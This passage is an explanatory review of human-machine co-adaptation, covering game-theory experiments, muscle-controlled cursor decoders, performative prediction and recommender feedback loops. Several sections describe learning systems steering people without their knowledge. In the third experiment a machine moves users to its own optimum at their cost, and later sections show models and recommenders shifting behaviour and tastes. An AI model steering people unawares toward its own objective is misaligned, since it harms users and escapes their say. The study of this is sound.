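In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one side leads by allowing for the other's reaction. If the person leads, m will follow h, so we can put m = h into the person's cost:

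c_H = (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125

This is lowest at h = 0.2, and m is then 0.2 as well.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

### Experiment 1: a faster machine helps the person

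In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action m 60 times per second, using gradient descent to reduce its own cost. At each step, m became (1 − α)m + αh, where h is the person's action and α is the adaptation gain. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven values of α from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the machine held m at −0.2, its Nash action, and at α = 1 it copied h immediately. Each person played two 40-second trials at each value, in random order. The program swapped left and right at random between trials so that people could not memorise a good position.

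Behaviour moved from the Nash equilibrium at the slowest setting (α = 0) to the Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest (α = 1). The average position did not differ significantly from Nash at α = 0 (P = 0.20, where P is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true average were exactly at the equilibrium) or from Stackelberg at α = 1 (P = 0.49). In both cases it was far from the other equilibrium. The published t statistics imply average positions of about −0.18 and +0.19, close to the predicted −0.2 and +0.2, so the lack of significant differences is not merely a result of low statistical power.

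This shift lowers the person's predicted cost by 44% and leaves the machine's unchanged. To see why speed matters, suppose that h and m are both 0.2 and the machine is slow. Moving to h = −0.07 immediately cuts the person's cost from 0.080 to 0.044, but m then gradually follows h, and the cost climbs to 0.108. The next move that immediately lowers the cost takes h further left, and the process ends at the Nash equilibrium. A fast machine reacts before the person has judged the move, so the bar shows the full effect on cost and the move no longer looks attractive.

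We can put this into a formula. Let f be the fraction of the machine's reaction that is complete when the person judges whether a small move helped. The person then stops moving at

h = (22f − 10)/(50 + 10f)

which gives −0.2 for f = 0 and +0.2 for f = 1. The table assumes that people judge each move after half a second. That figure is only illustrative.

| Adaptation gain α | Time for m to close 63% of its gap to h | Predicted h |
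|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 5.5 s | −0.16 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 s | −0.08 |
| 0.03 | 0.55 s | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 s | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 s | 0.20 |

A person who always followed the slope of the cost with m held fixed would end at the Nash equilibrium whatever the machine's speed. So the experiment suggests that people learn from the bar by trying small moves and watching what happens, and that patience would help against a slow machine. One participant said the task was "abusable if you kept your cursor still".

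### Experiment 2: a machine that models the person's reactions

In the second experiment, the machine followed a *policy*, a rule that sets m from h. It began with m = h and used its policy in pairs of 20-second trials. In the second trial of each pair, it added a small constant to m. The change in h divided by the change in m gave an estimate s of how strongly the person reacts to the machine. The machine then adopted the policy that would minimise its own cost if s stayed the same:

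m = [(1 − 2s)/(1 − s)] h

A person who responds perfectly to the first policy has s = −0.2, which raises the multiplier from 1 to 1.17. But the new policy changes the person's best response, so the machine has to estimate s again. As this repeats with perfect responses, the multiplier approaches 1.35 and s approaches −0.54. Economists call the end point a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, because each side correctly predicts how the other will react and acts optimally given that prediction. Here the equilibrium is at h = 0.28 and m = 0.37.

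The machine's predicted cost is higher there than with its opening policy, rising from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's falls from 0.080 to 0.060. Even an accurate estimate of s can mislead the machine, because it describes how the person reacts to the current policy, and the machine uses it to choose the next one. Iterative identification and redesign carries the same risk, but here the plant also changes in response to the redesign.

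After ten rounds, at the end of the session, the slopes of both sides' policies did not differ significantly from the prediction (P = 0.31 for the person and about 0.13 for the machine), but their actions did (P = 0.02 for the person's). The t statistics imply that the average h had covered only about two thirds of the distance from the Stackelberg point to the predicted one, and the average m about three quarters.

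### Experiment 3: a machine that selects the outcome

In the third experiment, the machine used the policy m = Lh and adjusted the slope L by trial and error. It used one slope for 20 seconds and a slightly different one for the next 20, compared its own cost in the two trials, and moved L in the direction that lowered that cost. It did this ten times, starting from L = 1. It never estimated the person's cost or even how the person reacted.

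With L fixed, the person can only choose a point on the line m = Lh. The table shows the person's best choice for several values of L.

| Slope L | Person's best h | Resulting m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.007 |
| 5/11 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.018 |

At L = 5/11, the person's best choice is exactly the machine's optimum. From h = m = 0, moving right raises the person's cost by 2/15 per unit of h, and a rise in m lowers it by 22/75 per unit of m. If m rises by 5/11 for each unit of h, the two effects cancel and the person has no reason to move. The machine has to react to h to get this result, because if it holds m at its preferred value, the person moves left, as the last row shows.

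Game theorists call this outcome a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*. The leader commits to a rule for reacting instead of a single action, much as a government sets a tax schedule and lets people decide how much to earn. Of all the lines through the machine's optimum, this one is also the worst for the person. On any of them, the person can choose h = 0 and have a cost of 0.096, and on every line except this one, whose slope is 5/11, another choice gives a lower cost.

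People moved most of the way to the machine's optimum. The final actions were clearly different from the Stackelberg point but not significantly different from the machine's optimum (P = 0.07 for h and 0.06 for m). The machine's final cost was also not significantly above its minimum (P = 0.07). However, the slopes of both policies still differed from the predicted values (P = 0.01 for each).

These near misses deserve some caution because the published t statistics and effect sizes for this experiment fit about 10 observations, although Chasnov and colleagues report 20 participants. With 20 observations and the same effect sizes, the final actions would have differed significantly from the machine's optimum. From the same statistics, the average h was about 0.04 and the final L was about 0.53. The best response to that slope is 0.03, so most of the remaining gap probably exists because the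 machine had not finished learning, rather than because the person resisted.

Several variations support the main result. With a starting slope of 0, people again ended near the machine's optimum. Another version, with 18 people, moved the machine's optimum to each of nine positions, and people's actions moved towards those too. All three experiments also gave similar results with non-quadratic costs.

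### Why this is not an instability

The loop in the third experiment is stable, unlike the loops that failed under the MIT rule and in Rohrs's simulations. Chasnov and colleagues prove that L = 5/11 is a stable resting point if the machine takes small enough steps and the person responds optimally. All signals stay bounded and settle, so an engineer watching for drift, bursts or growing errors would find nothing to correct.

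The person's behaviour also looks faultless, because their regret at the end point is zero when measured against the best action for the machine's current policy. The loss appears only in comparison with the policy in use at the start of the session. Relative to that policy, the person's predicted cost rises by 20%, from 0.080 to 0.096. The bar becomes about 10% taller over some seven minutes of play, and the participant cannot see that a change in policy caused it.

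Whether the machine gains at the person's expense also depends on the baseline. Both sides are better off at the machine's optimum than at the Nash equilibrium, so a person who had first played against a slow machine might have welcomed the change. The person would still have had no say in where the loop settled, because the machine's update law follows only the machine's cost function.

In his dissertation, *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, Chasnov (2024) warns that highly capable AI systems may find ways to influence people without their realising it. In the third experiment, even a program with one adjustable number could do this. A person who understood how the machine learned could try to influence it in return, for instance by accepting a taller bar in some trials to push L elsewhere. The machine could then allow for that, and so on without end. Chasnov and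 colleagues did not observe such an escalation, but their participants knew neither m nor the machine's cost, and had little time to work out either.

### What the person sees, and whose cost the machine reduces

Two extensions from the same group change the display and the machine's goal. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment with actions of up to two dimensions and 30 people per version. The games' Nash and Stackelberg points lay at −0.25 and +0.25 in each dimension. When both sides had two-dimensional actions, people settled near the Nash point at an adaptation gain of 0.001, about halfway between the two points at 0.01, and near the Stackelberg point at 0.1.

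Another group then saw a small map around the cursor, with lighter dots where the cost would be lower. This moved people back towards the Nash equilibrium. The map was correct for the machine's current action but did not show how the machine would react to a move, so it showed reductions in cost that would disappear once the machine reacted. At a gain of 0.01, the person's cost rose instead of continuing to fall as adaptation got faster. The map seems to have encouraged people to ignore the machine's reactions.

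In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave the person and the machine the same cost, ½h² + ½m², but let only the person see it. The machine had to find the minimum, at h = m = 0, using only the person's actions.

Suppose the machine starts with m = 0.4. In one trial it holds m at 0.4, and the person's best action is h = 0. In another it sets m = h + 0.4, which gives the person some control over m. The person's best action is then h = −0.2, which lowers m to 0.2 and halves the cost. The machine takes 0.2 as its new starting value and repeats the procedure. If the person always responds perfectly, m halves in every round.

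In the experiment, 80 people played this one-dimensional version for ten rounds, and another 60 played versions with two-dimensional actions for one or both sides. The machine's estimates consistently approached the minimum, and in the one-dimensional version they closely matched a simulation of perfect responses. As in the third experiment, the machine varied its policy and measured how people responded, but this update law used their choices to move toward the person's own optimum. The two sides' goals were identical by design, so the experiment does not show how the method would behave if the goals conflicted.

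Neither extension is an independent replication. All these studies used actions with one or two dimensions and short sessions, about 10 to 14 minutes in the original experiments. Participants also could not see the machine's action, which made steering harder to notice and resist. That alone need not prevent people from reaching an equilibrium, since *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* discusses people who reached Nash equilibria while feeling only forces from each other's movements.

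The most important limit is that the experimenters prescribed the person's cost, c_H, and displayed it continuously. They could therefore calculate every equilibrium in advance and check whether a response was optimal. Someone using a muscle-controlled cursor or an AI assistant sees no such display. Their goals may be unclear to them or change with use, and then there is no fixed c_H from which to calculate an equilibrium.

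## Muscle-controlled cursors whose decoder learns alongside the user

In the online games, the program read the person's action directly from the position of a mouse or finger. With a muscle-controlled cursor, electrodes on the skin record the electrical activity of muscles (*electromyography*, or EMG). The decoder then estimates from these signals where the user wants the cursor to go. Engineers can fit the decoder to recorded signals, but meanwhile the user changes their muscle activity to suit the decoder. Each side therefore learns from slightly outdated data that the other has helped to produce. Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017), in *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*, describe their model as the first general formulation of this difficulty.

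### Two corrections for one error

Suppose the user wants to move the cursor by 1 unit. Let s be the strength of the muscle signal that the user produces for this, and d the number by which the decoder multiplies it. The cursor then moves by ds, and the error is 1 − ds. If both sides follow the slope of the squared error, their updates are

d → d + g_d s (1 − ds)

s → s + g_u d (1 − ds)

where g_d and g_u are the adaptation gains of the decoder and the user. Researchers in this field call them learning rates. Near d = s = 1, one round of updates multiplies a small error by 1 − g_d − g_u. The two rates add up because each side corrects the error without allowing for the other's correction.

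| User's rate | Decoder's rate | Error left after one round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 60% | settles slowly |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | almost none | settles at once |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −40% | overshoots, then settles |
| 1.2 | 0 | −20% | overshoots, then settles |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −140% | oscillates with growing errors |

A user with a learning rate of 1.2 can master a fixed decoder, and a decoder with the same rate can fit a user who doesn't change. They fail when both adapt at once, so testing each one alone would not reveal the problem.

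In simulations of two linear learners, Müller and colleagues found that the pair easily stalled or got out of step at some settings. Mid-range learning rates for the machine worked best, largely regardless of the human's rate. They confirmed this with people steering a distorted cursor, who also rated the mid-range settings highest. The small example suggests why one rate can suit many users. With a decoder rate of 0.5, at most 40% of the error remains after a round for any user rate between 0.1 and 0.9.

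Without further terms, every pair with ds = 1 is equally good, so noise can make d and s drift along a line, much as the heated tank's estimates did. Away from d = s = 1, the error multiplier is 1 − g_d s² − g_u d². With both rates at 0.2, a pair at d = s = 1 settles smoothly, but the loop becomes unstable if d drifts above about 3.15, because the decoder then amplifies the user's signal so strongly that even a small correction overshoots.

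Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, removes this line by adding a penalty λ(d² + s²) to the squared error. The two learners then settle at d = s = √(1 − λ), or at the negatives of these values. She derives a separate speed limit for each learner; in the notation used here, each rate must stay below 2. But these limits are for λ = 0.5, where the two corrections do not interact near the resting point and the cursor covers only half the intended distance. With λ = 0.1, the cursor covers 90% of the distance, but two equal rates must stay below 1.11, only slightly above the limit of 1 with no penalty.

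### The Washington experiment

Madduri's thesis also contains the full account of a University of Washington experiment that she and her colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), the university's article about the work that April, quotes Amy Orsborn, one of the two senior researchers, as saying that the design of such interfaces had until then been "always ad hoc". Meta Reality Labs Research, which Orsborn advises, helped to fund the work, and Meta has its own EMG wristband.

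Fourteen people with no known motor disorders wore a grid of 64 electrodes on the dominant forearm, over a muscle that bends the wrist back. They steered a cursor to follow a target that moved unpredictably around a screen. The decoder multiplied the 64 signals by 128 weights to get the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed. The program was meant to update the decoder every 20 seconds, but in practice updated it about every 18.

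At each update, the program computed the weights that would have best moved the cursor towards the target during the previous 20 seconds, with a penalty on the size of the weights. It then moved the decoder's weights part of the way to these new values. Madduri tested two values for each of three settings. Each of two blocks included all eight combinations in random order, with one five-minute trial per combination.

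| Setting | Values | Effect on tracking | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 25% or 75% of the way to the new fit | worse at 75% | muscle strategy changed less at 75% |
| Penalty on decoder size | 100 or 1,000 | no significant difference | stronger muscle responses at 1,000 |
| Starting decoder | random weights, all positive or all negative | no significant difference | slight differences at most |

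The learning rate had a consistent effect. Madduri reports P = 0.0001 for the improvement in tracking within a trial, the lowest value her test can give with 14 people, so all of them must have improved more with the slow decoder. In pilot tests, moving 50% of the way gave results similar to 25%. The experiment shows that 75% was too fast, but it didn't include a rate slow enough to hold performance back.

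The heavier penalty made the decoder less sensitive, and on average users responded with stronger muscle activity. They did not compensate fully, so the cursor moved more slowly. Madduri sorted the users into three groups by eye. Some mainly changed their effort and kept the cursor's speed, some kept their effort and let the speed change, and others changed both. The null result for tracking is expected, since she chose the two penalties partly because they had not affected tracking in pilot tests.

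The team's game-theoretic framework predicted the direction of these effects. It could not have predicted that 75% would be too fast and 50% would not, because that depends on the user's learning rate, which Madduri could not estimate in advance. The preprint, *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, nevertheless says that the framework predicted the outcome.

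### Why faster updating tracked worse

Overshoot is one possible cause. Suppose the user corrects an error during a 20-second window. The new fit still reflects the uncorrected signals from early in that window, so the decoder corrects part of the same error again, and the user has to undo the excess. But the fast decoder moves only three quarters of the way to each fit, so in the one-number example, if the user doesn't overshoot, the excess would be at most three quarters of the original error and would shrink with each round.

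Noise is another possible explanation. Madduri suggests that slow updating is less sensitive to random fluctuations in muscle activity and to changes in effort. Each fit sets 128 weights from 20 seconds of data, and neighbouring electrodes, only 8 mm apart, probably record much the same activity. If the errors of successive fits are independent, we estimate that the slow decoder's typical error is 38% of a single fit's, and the fast decoder's is 77%. The fast decoder also jumps about three and a half times as far from one update to the next, so its users had to cope with a new and fairly arbitrary change every 18 seconds.

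Couraud, Cattaert and colleagues (2018) found the same trade-off in *Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system*. A computer reconstructed a person's wrist force from EMG, and the researchers rotated the directions in which the muscles seemed to pull. People adapt to such rotations in a well-understood way, so the researchers could simulate the user as well as the machine. A low machine gain kept the final errors smallest but adapted slowly and incompletely, while a higher gain adapted faster but amplified noise. After checking these predictions on people, they tested a varying gain, which combined the advantages of both.

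Madduri acknowledges that high-performing interfaces with implanted electrodes often adapt quickly. She suggests that the experienced users of these interfaces may learn at a different speed from her beginners, and that designers should match the decoder's learning rate to each user's. If Müller and colleagues are right that the machine's best learning rate hardly depends on the human, this matching may help little. Cleaner signals would also allow faster updating, whatever the user's learning rate.

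### Did the users really change less?

To measure how users controlled the cursor, Madduri fitted a linear model of each person every 20 seconds. The model predicts the 64 muscle signals from the target's position and velocity and the cursor's errors in both. It has 512 coefficients, plus a constant for each signal. Cursor movements reconstructed from the model accounted for 72% of the variation in position and 75% in velocity. She notes that the model doesn't generalise well.

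For perfect tracking, the product of the decoder and the user's response to the target's velocity should equal 1 along each axis and 0 between them. When the decoder updated slowly, the pairs of decoder and user model moved towards this ideal. When it updated quickly, they fell short of it, and the user model changed less between the start and end of a trial than it did with slow updating. Madduri suggests that the decoder may have changed too fast for users to match.

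Waggoner (2026) objects in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that such a fitted model does not uniquely determine how the user adapts. His proof constructs a user whose behaviour changes within each window in a way the fit misses entirely. He also argues that a user who never changes can appear to change, because the decoder alters the situations in which the program observes them.

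His argument needs a qualification. If the user's response is exactly linear and the model includes everything the user responds to, the fit recovers that response from any sufficiently varied data. But muscles have limits. For example, a user's signal might equal the tracking error between −1 and 1, then stay at −1 or 1 for errors outside that range. A linear fit gives a slope of 1 when the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, but 0.69 when they are spread evenly between −2 and 2, even though the user has not changed.

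This matters for the Washington result because errors shrank more in the slow trials, so the fitted model could have changed more in those trials even if the users had learned nothing extra. Waggoner recommends adding random changes to the decoder that are independent of everything else in the loop. That would be another use of persistent excitation, but it would make the cursor less steady for users.

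The evidence that users learned something during the session is better. Both blocks contained the same eight combinations of settings, but errors in the middle and at the end of trials were lower in the second block. The program reset the decoder at the start of every trial, so this improvement must have come from the users, although some of it may reflect familiarity with the task rather than with the decoder. The comparison does not show which learning rate helped users more.

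### Starting from a poor decoder

The starting decoders in this experiment were almost useless. Madduri's processing makes the muscle signals nearly always positive, so a decoder with only positive weights can only push the cursor towards one corner of the screen. She warned participants that they might have no control at first, and the program returned the cursor to the centre if it stayed at an edge for more than 3.3 seconds.

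Users recovered without any calibration session, partly because the updates soon replace the decoder's starting weights. With slow updating, the starting weights make up 24% of the current ones after five updates, or about 90 seconds, and 1% by the end of the trial. With fast updating, they make up less than 2% after three updates.

*Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* describes how users adapt to make up for a decoder's poor initial performance. They may therefore practise a correction that the next decoder update makes unnecessary. The one-number example shows the worst case, in which the decoder starts with the wrong sign (d = −1, s = 1) and the cursor moves backwards. If the decoder's rate is 0.7 and the user's is 0.3, the decoder changes sign, and the cursor covers 95% of the intended distance after five rounds. If the rates are swapped,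 the user reverses the muscle signal instead, and d and s both settle at negative values.

If both rates are 0.3, both sides adjust by the same amount. After one round d is −0.4 and s is 0.4, and both then move towards zero. The cursor hardly moves, and the updates become tiny because each is proportional to the other side's value. Learning stalls until noise eventually breaks the tie.

Madduri's model accordingly predicts that the starting decoder could lead users to reverse their muscle strategy completely, but users did not do so. She found only slight differences between the final pairs, and suggests that people prefer some ways of using their muscles from the start.

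### Good tracking now or skill later

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, question whether the decoder needs to keep adapting. Under their assumptions, co-adaptation cannot outperform the best fixed decoder combined with optimal learning by the user. In the one-number example, any nonzero fixed d allows perfect control once the user has found s = 1/d. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) reports that co-adaptation can beat a fixed decoder under mild assumptions. These results need not conflict, since a designer seldom knows the best fixed decoder for a new user.

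Simulations by De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, also favour co-adaptation over learning by the user alone. According to Madduri, the simulated users seek rewards, while the decoder adapts to the patterns of variation in their signals. Such a decoder can be updated without information about the user's goal. The Washington decoder needs that information because its update rule is based on the assumption that the user always wants to move towards the target. This assumption holds in a tracking task but often not in daily life.

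A fixed decoder helps by keeping the user's practice useful. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) reviews research on implanted devices, much of it in animals. When experimenters rotate a familiar decoder's output, subjects can compensate within tens to hundreds of trials, largely by aiming elsewhere. Learning a new decoder takes several days, but the skill then returns quickly and resists interference from other tasks. Fully retraining the decoder every day disrupts this learning, while adapting it occasionally preserves signs of skill.

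If a user has learned to send s = 0.5 to a decoder with d = 2, and an engineer resets d to 1 overnight, the same signal moves the cursor only half as far as intended. The new decoder may work well within minutes, but the user has lost the benefit of the earlier practice. Never updating the decoder also causes problems, because electrodes shift and signals drift. Madduri cites a 2020 study by Silversmith and colleagues in which a decoder for brain signals adapted over months. The user still formed a stable skill, and later added a mouse click without losing control of the cursor.

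The best decoder rate for tracking need not be the best for the user's learning. In the example with a user rate of 0.3, a decoder rate of 0.7 removes a small error in one round, and the user contributes 30% of the correction. With a decoder rate of 0.1, reducing the error to 1% takes about nine rounds, but the user contributes 75%. Someone who needs to type a message would want the faster decoder. In rehabilitation, which aims to retrain the person's muscles, the slower one may be better even though the cursor stays less accurate for longer.

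In the Washington experiment, slow updating gave better tracking and apparently more change in the users, so the results did not show this conflict. But users may change their muscle strategy without gaining a lasting skill, and they had little chance to build one in five-minute trials that each started with a fresh decoder. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, recommends that researchers report improvement by the user separately from improvement by the model. Researchers could do this by training two groups with decoders that update at different rates, then freezing each person's decoder and testing everyone again on later days. Signal drift would make the cursor somewhat worse during those tests, so researchers would also have to measure it.

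## Predictors and recommenders that change the people they learn from

The decoder of a muscle-controlled cursor adapts to one person, whose target the program knows. Companies also retrain predictors on data from millions of people, and the predictions influence what those people do next. A bank that expects a loan applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic service that reports a clear road sends drivers onto it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions *performative* and ask when repeated retraining on the resulting data converges.

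### When retraining converges

Suppose a firm predicts a quantity whose average is 10 plus e times the firm's last prediction. If the firm minimises squared error, each retraining sets its prediction to the average just observed. The table starts from a prediction of 0.

| e | Predictions after each retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | approaches 20 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | grows without limit |
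| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | approaches 6.67 |
| −1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | swings ever more widely |

A prediction of 10/(1 − e) comes true exactly. At e = 0.5 this prediction is 20, twice the value without any reaction, just as the plant that resisted control with strength 0.5 needed twice the gain. At e = 1.2 the formula gives −50, but retraining moves the predictions away from that value unless the first one is exactly −50.

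For the general case, let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a data point z. Perdomo and colleagues define three terms:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits the reaction. If θ changes by some amount, D(θ) moves by at most ε times that amount, measured by how far one must shift the data points on average to turn one distribution into the other.
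- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining then returns the same model.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

Their theorem assumes two properties of the loss. *Strong convexity* γ means the slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit θ moves away from its best value. *Smoothness* β means shifting a data point by one unit changes this slope by at most β. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

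To see why, take two models that differ by δ. The data they produce differ by at most εδ, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βεδ. Where one loss has its minimum, its slope is zero, so the other's slope is at most βεδ. Since that slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, the other minimum is at most (εβ/γ)δ away. Each retraining therefore multiplies the gap between any two models by at most εβ/γ, and if this factor is below one, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting model. Squared error has γ = β = 2, so the condition in the table is that e lies between −1 and 1.

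Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of these conditions doesn't hold. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever, and no stable prediction exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to random mixtures of models. In this example, the firm could choose at random between predicting 0.5 and predicting a value just below it. Half of the outcomes would then be 1, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better on the combined data.

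Convergence can also be hard to recognise. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that engineers stop retraining once the updates fall below a threshold. With e = 0.95 and a threshold of 1, the firm would stop at about 181, although the stable prediction is 200.

### Stable models that perform badly

In the table, the stable prediction is also the optimal one, because only noise remains in the error. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the two differ. A simplified version has two equally large groups of people. For a score θ, the model predicts that an event will happen to a fraction 0.5 + θ of one group and 0.5 − θ of the other. The true fractions are 0.5 ± (0.2 + 0.2θ), so people move part of the way towards what the model predicts.

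| Model | Predicted | Actual | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.33 | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.1833 |

The stable model is accurate about both groups, while the optimal model exaggerates in a way that makes people more predictable. In a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call these two ways of reducing the loss *learning* and *steering*. Moving from the stable to the optimal model raises the error on the existing data to 0.1944, and steering then lowers the error to 0.1833. "Optimal" refers only to the predictor's loss, and the people who were steered may well be worse off.

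A stable model can also be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with an example that we can read as a shop's advertising. Let θ, between 0 and 10, be how heavily the shop promotes a product, and let demand z be 0.75θ. The shop's profit is θz − θ²/2. If the shop takes demand as given, its best choice is θ = z. A shop that starts at 8 observes a demand of 6, cuts promotion to 6, observes 4.5, and so on. Its profit falls from 16 to 9 to 5.1 and eventually to zero, whereas constant promotion at 10 would earn 25. The sensitivity of 0.75 is below the limit of 1, so the convergence theorem guarantees that the shop converges to zero promotion, the least profitable choice.

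At that point the shop sees no demand, so its data give it no reason to promote anything. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. The linear-quadratic controller whose wrong gain confirmed its own estimates was stuck in a similar way. Miller and colleagues escape this by first estimating how the data respond to the model, then choosing the model that would be best if that estimate were correct. This is certainty equivalence applied to a population. The shop could find the factor 0.75 by trying two levels of promotion, but a company that predicts human behaviour would have to try different models on people.

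### A model of drifting preferences

The basic theory assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. This is a poor description of a recommender, because months of watching may change what a person likes. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes by a vector p of length 1 and each item by a vector q of length 1. The user's liking for the item is the product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After the user sees q, the tastes become

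p + η (p·q) q, rescaled to length 1

where η sets how strongly people react. Tastes move towards items the user likes and away from items the user dislikes.

If the recommender keeps showing the same item, the tangent of the angle between p and q shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. With η = 0.1 and a starting angle of 60 degrees, liking rises from 0.5 to 0.83 after ten showings and to 0.995 after thirty. If liking starts at −0.5, it falls to −0.995 instead. A recommender can therefore get high ratings by repeatedly showing an item that the user mildly likes at first. Its regret, measured against perfect liking at every step, stays below a constant however long it runs. Users who start near the same item all converge to it and lose their differences, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*.

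Their remedy is to mix items at random so that the pulls on the user's tastes balance. Suppose two items lie 30 degrees to either side of the user's original tastes, and the recommender shows each half the time. If the user also becomes less sensitive over time, their tastes will, with high probability, stay close to where they began. The drawback is that liking stays near 0.87, whereas repeating a single item would soon push it towards 1. With items 60 degrees to either side, the method fails because the mixture pulls more strongly sideways than towards the original tastes. The recommender also has to work out the original tastes from the user's reactions to items that are already changing them. Finally, the method assumes that the original tastes are worth preserving, and someone who wants to discover new music might disagree.

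Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. In their model, a user's interest in an item rises by a small step after a click and falls by the same step if the user ignores the item. Interest then moves to one extreme or the other, even if the system recommends items at random, though it moves more slowly in that case. Random exploration can speed up this drift by helping the system find the items for which interest reinforces itself fastest. Jiang and colleagues recommend a steady supply of new items and a limit on how often each one appears.

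Both models assume that exposure reinforces liking. If a click lowered interest instead, as it might when people get bored, Jiang and colleagues' equation would keep returning interest to the middle. We can't determine from the mathematics whether a click raises or lowers real users' interest.

### What experiments have found

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. They ran four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, on a site they built to resemble YouTube. In three of the experiments, people chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more, with either three on the same side as the last video or two on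 each side. In the fourth experiment, people watched a set sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

Liu and colleagues warn that sessions of 15 to 30 minutes cannot rule out effects of long exposure or on a small group of susceptible people. Their recommendation rules did not learn from the participants, so the experiments tested only how people respond to recommendations.

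A longer experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), did find a change. It randomly assigned active American users of X (4,965 of them, according to Nature Asia) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved some opinions in a conservative direction. According to a passage quoted from the paper, users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other side did not detectably change.

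Switching the algorithm off did not have an effect comparable to switching it on. According to a summary of *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, users had started to follow conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and those activists' posts kept appearing in their feeds afterwards. This may also explain why switching the algorithm off left attitudes unchanged in earlier experiments on Meta's platforms. The surveys measured opinions directly, so they are better evidence that people changed than clicks would be. But the experiment compared the algorithm only with no algorithm. A fixed ranking that favoured the same posts might have had the same effect, so the result doesn't show that learning from users' reactions mattered.

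Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a recommender's learning on one of China's largest short-video apps. For a week in 2022, the app promoted short clips in which celebrities told viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these clips higher for a random tenth of its users until each had received one. In a sample of 200,000 users, those assigned to the promotion spent 14.75% more time on the app during those hours than the control group. Eight weeks later, the difference was still 3.6%.

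Luo and colleagues think the app had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn whether they liked it. The clips then worked like a test signal, and the recommender updated its estimates from how users responded. Afterwards it recommended more videos about games, anime and sports, which appeal to the same viewers, and fewer about cars and books.

The main effect, an increase in late-night use, is solid. The published standard errors treat each user's days as independent, but even if all eight days of a user's data were identical, the correct standard errors would be less than three times larger and the increase would still be clear. Some of the smaller shifts between categories might not be clear after that correction. The explanation for the increase is less certain, because users also played a larger share of what the app recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues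 attribute this to better matching within categories. They note that time spent on live streams, which a separate system handles, did not change. This is evidence against users having become more attached to the app as a whole, but they could still have formed a habit of watching short videos at night.

### A changed taste or a changed menu

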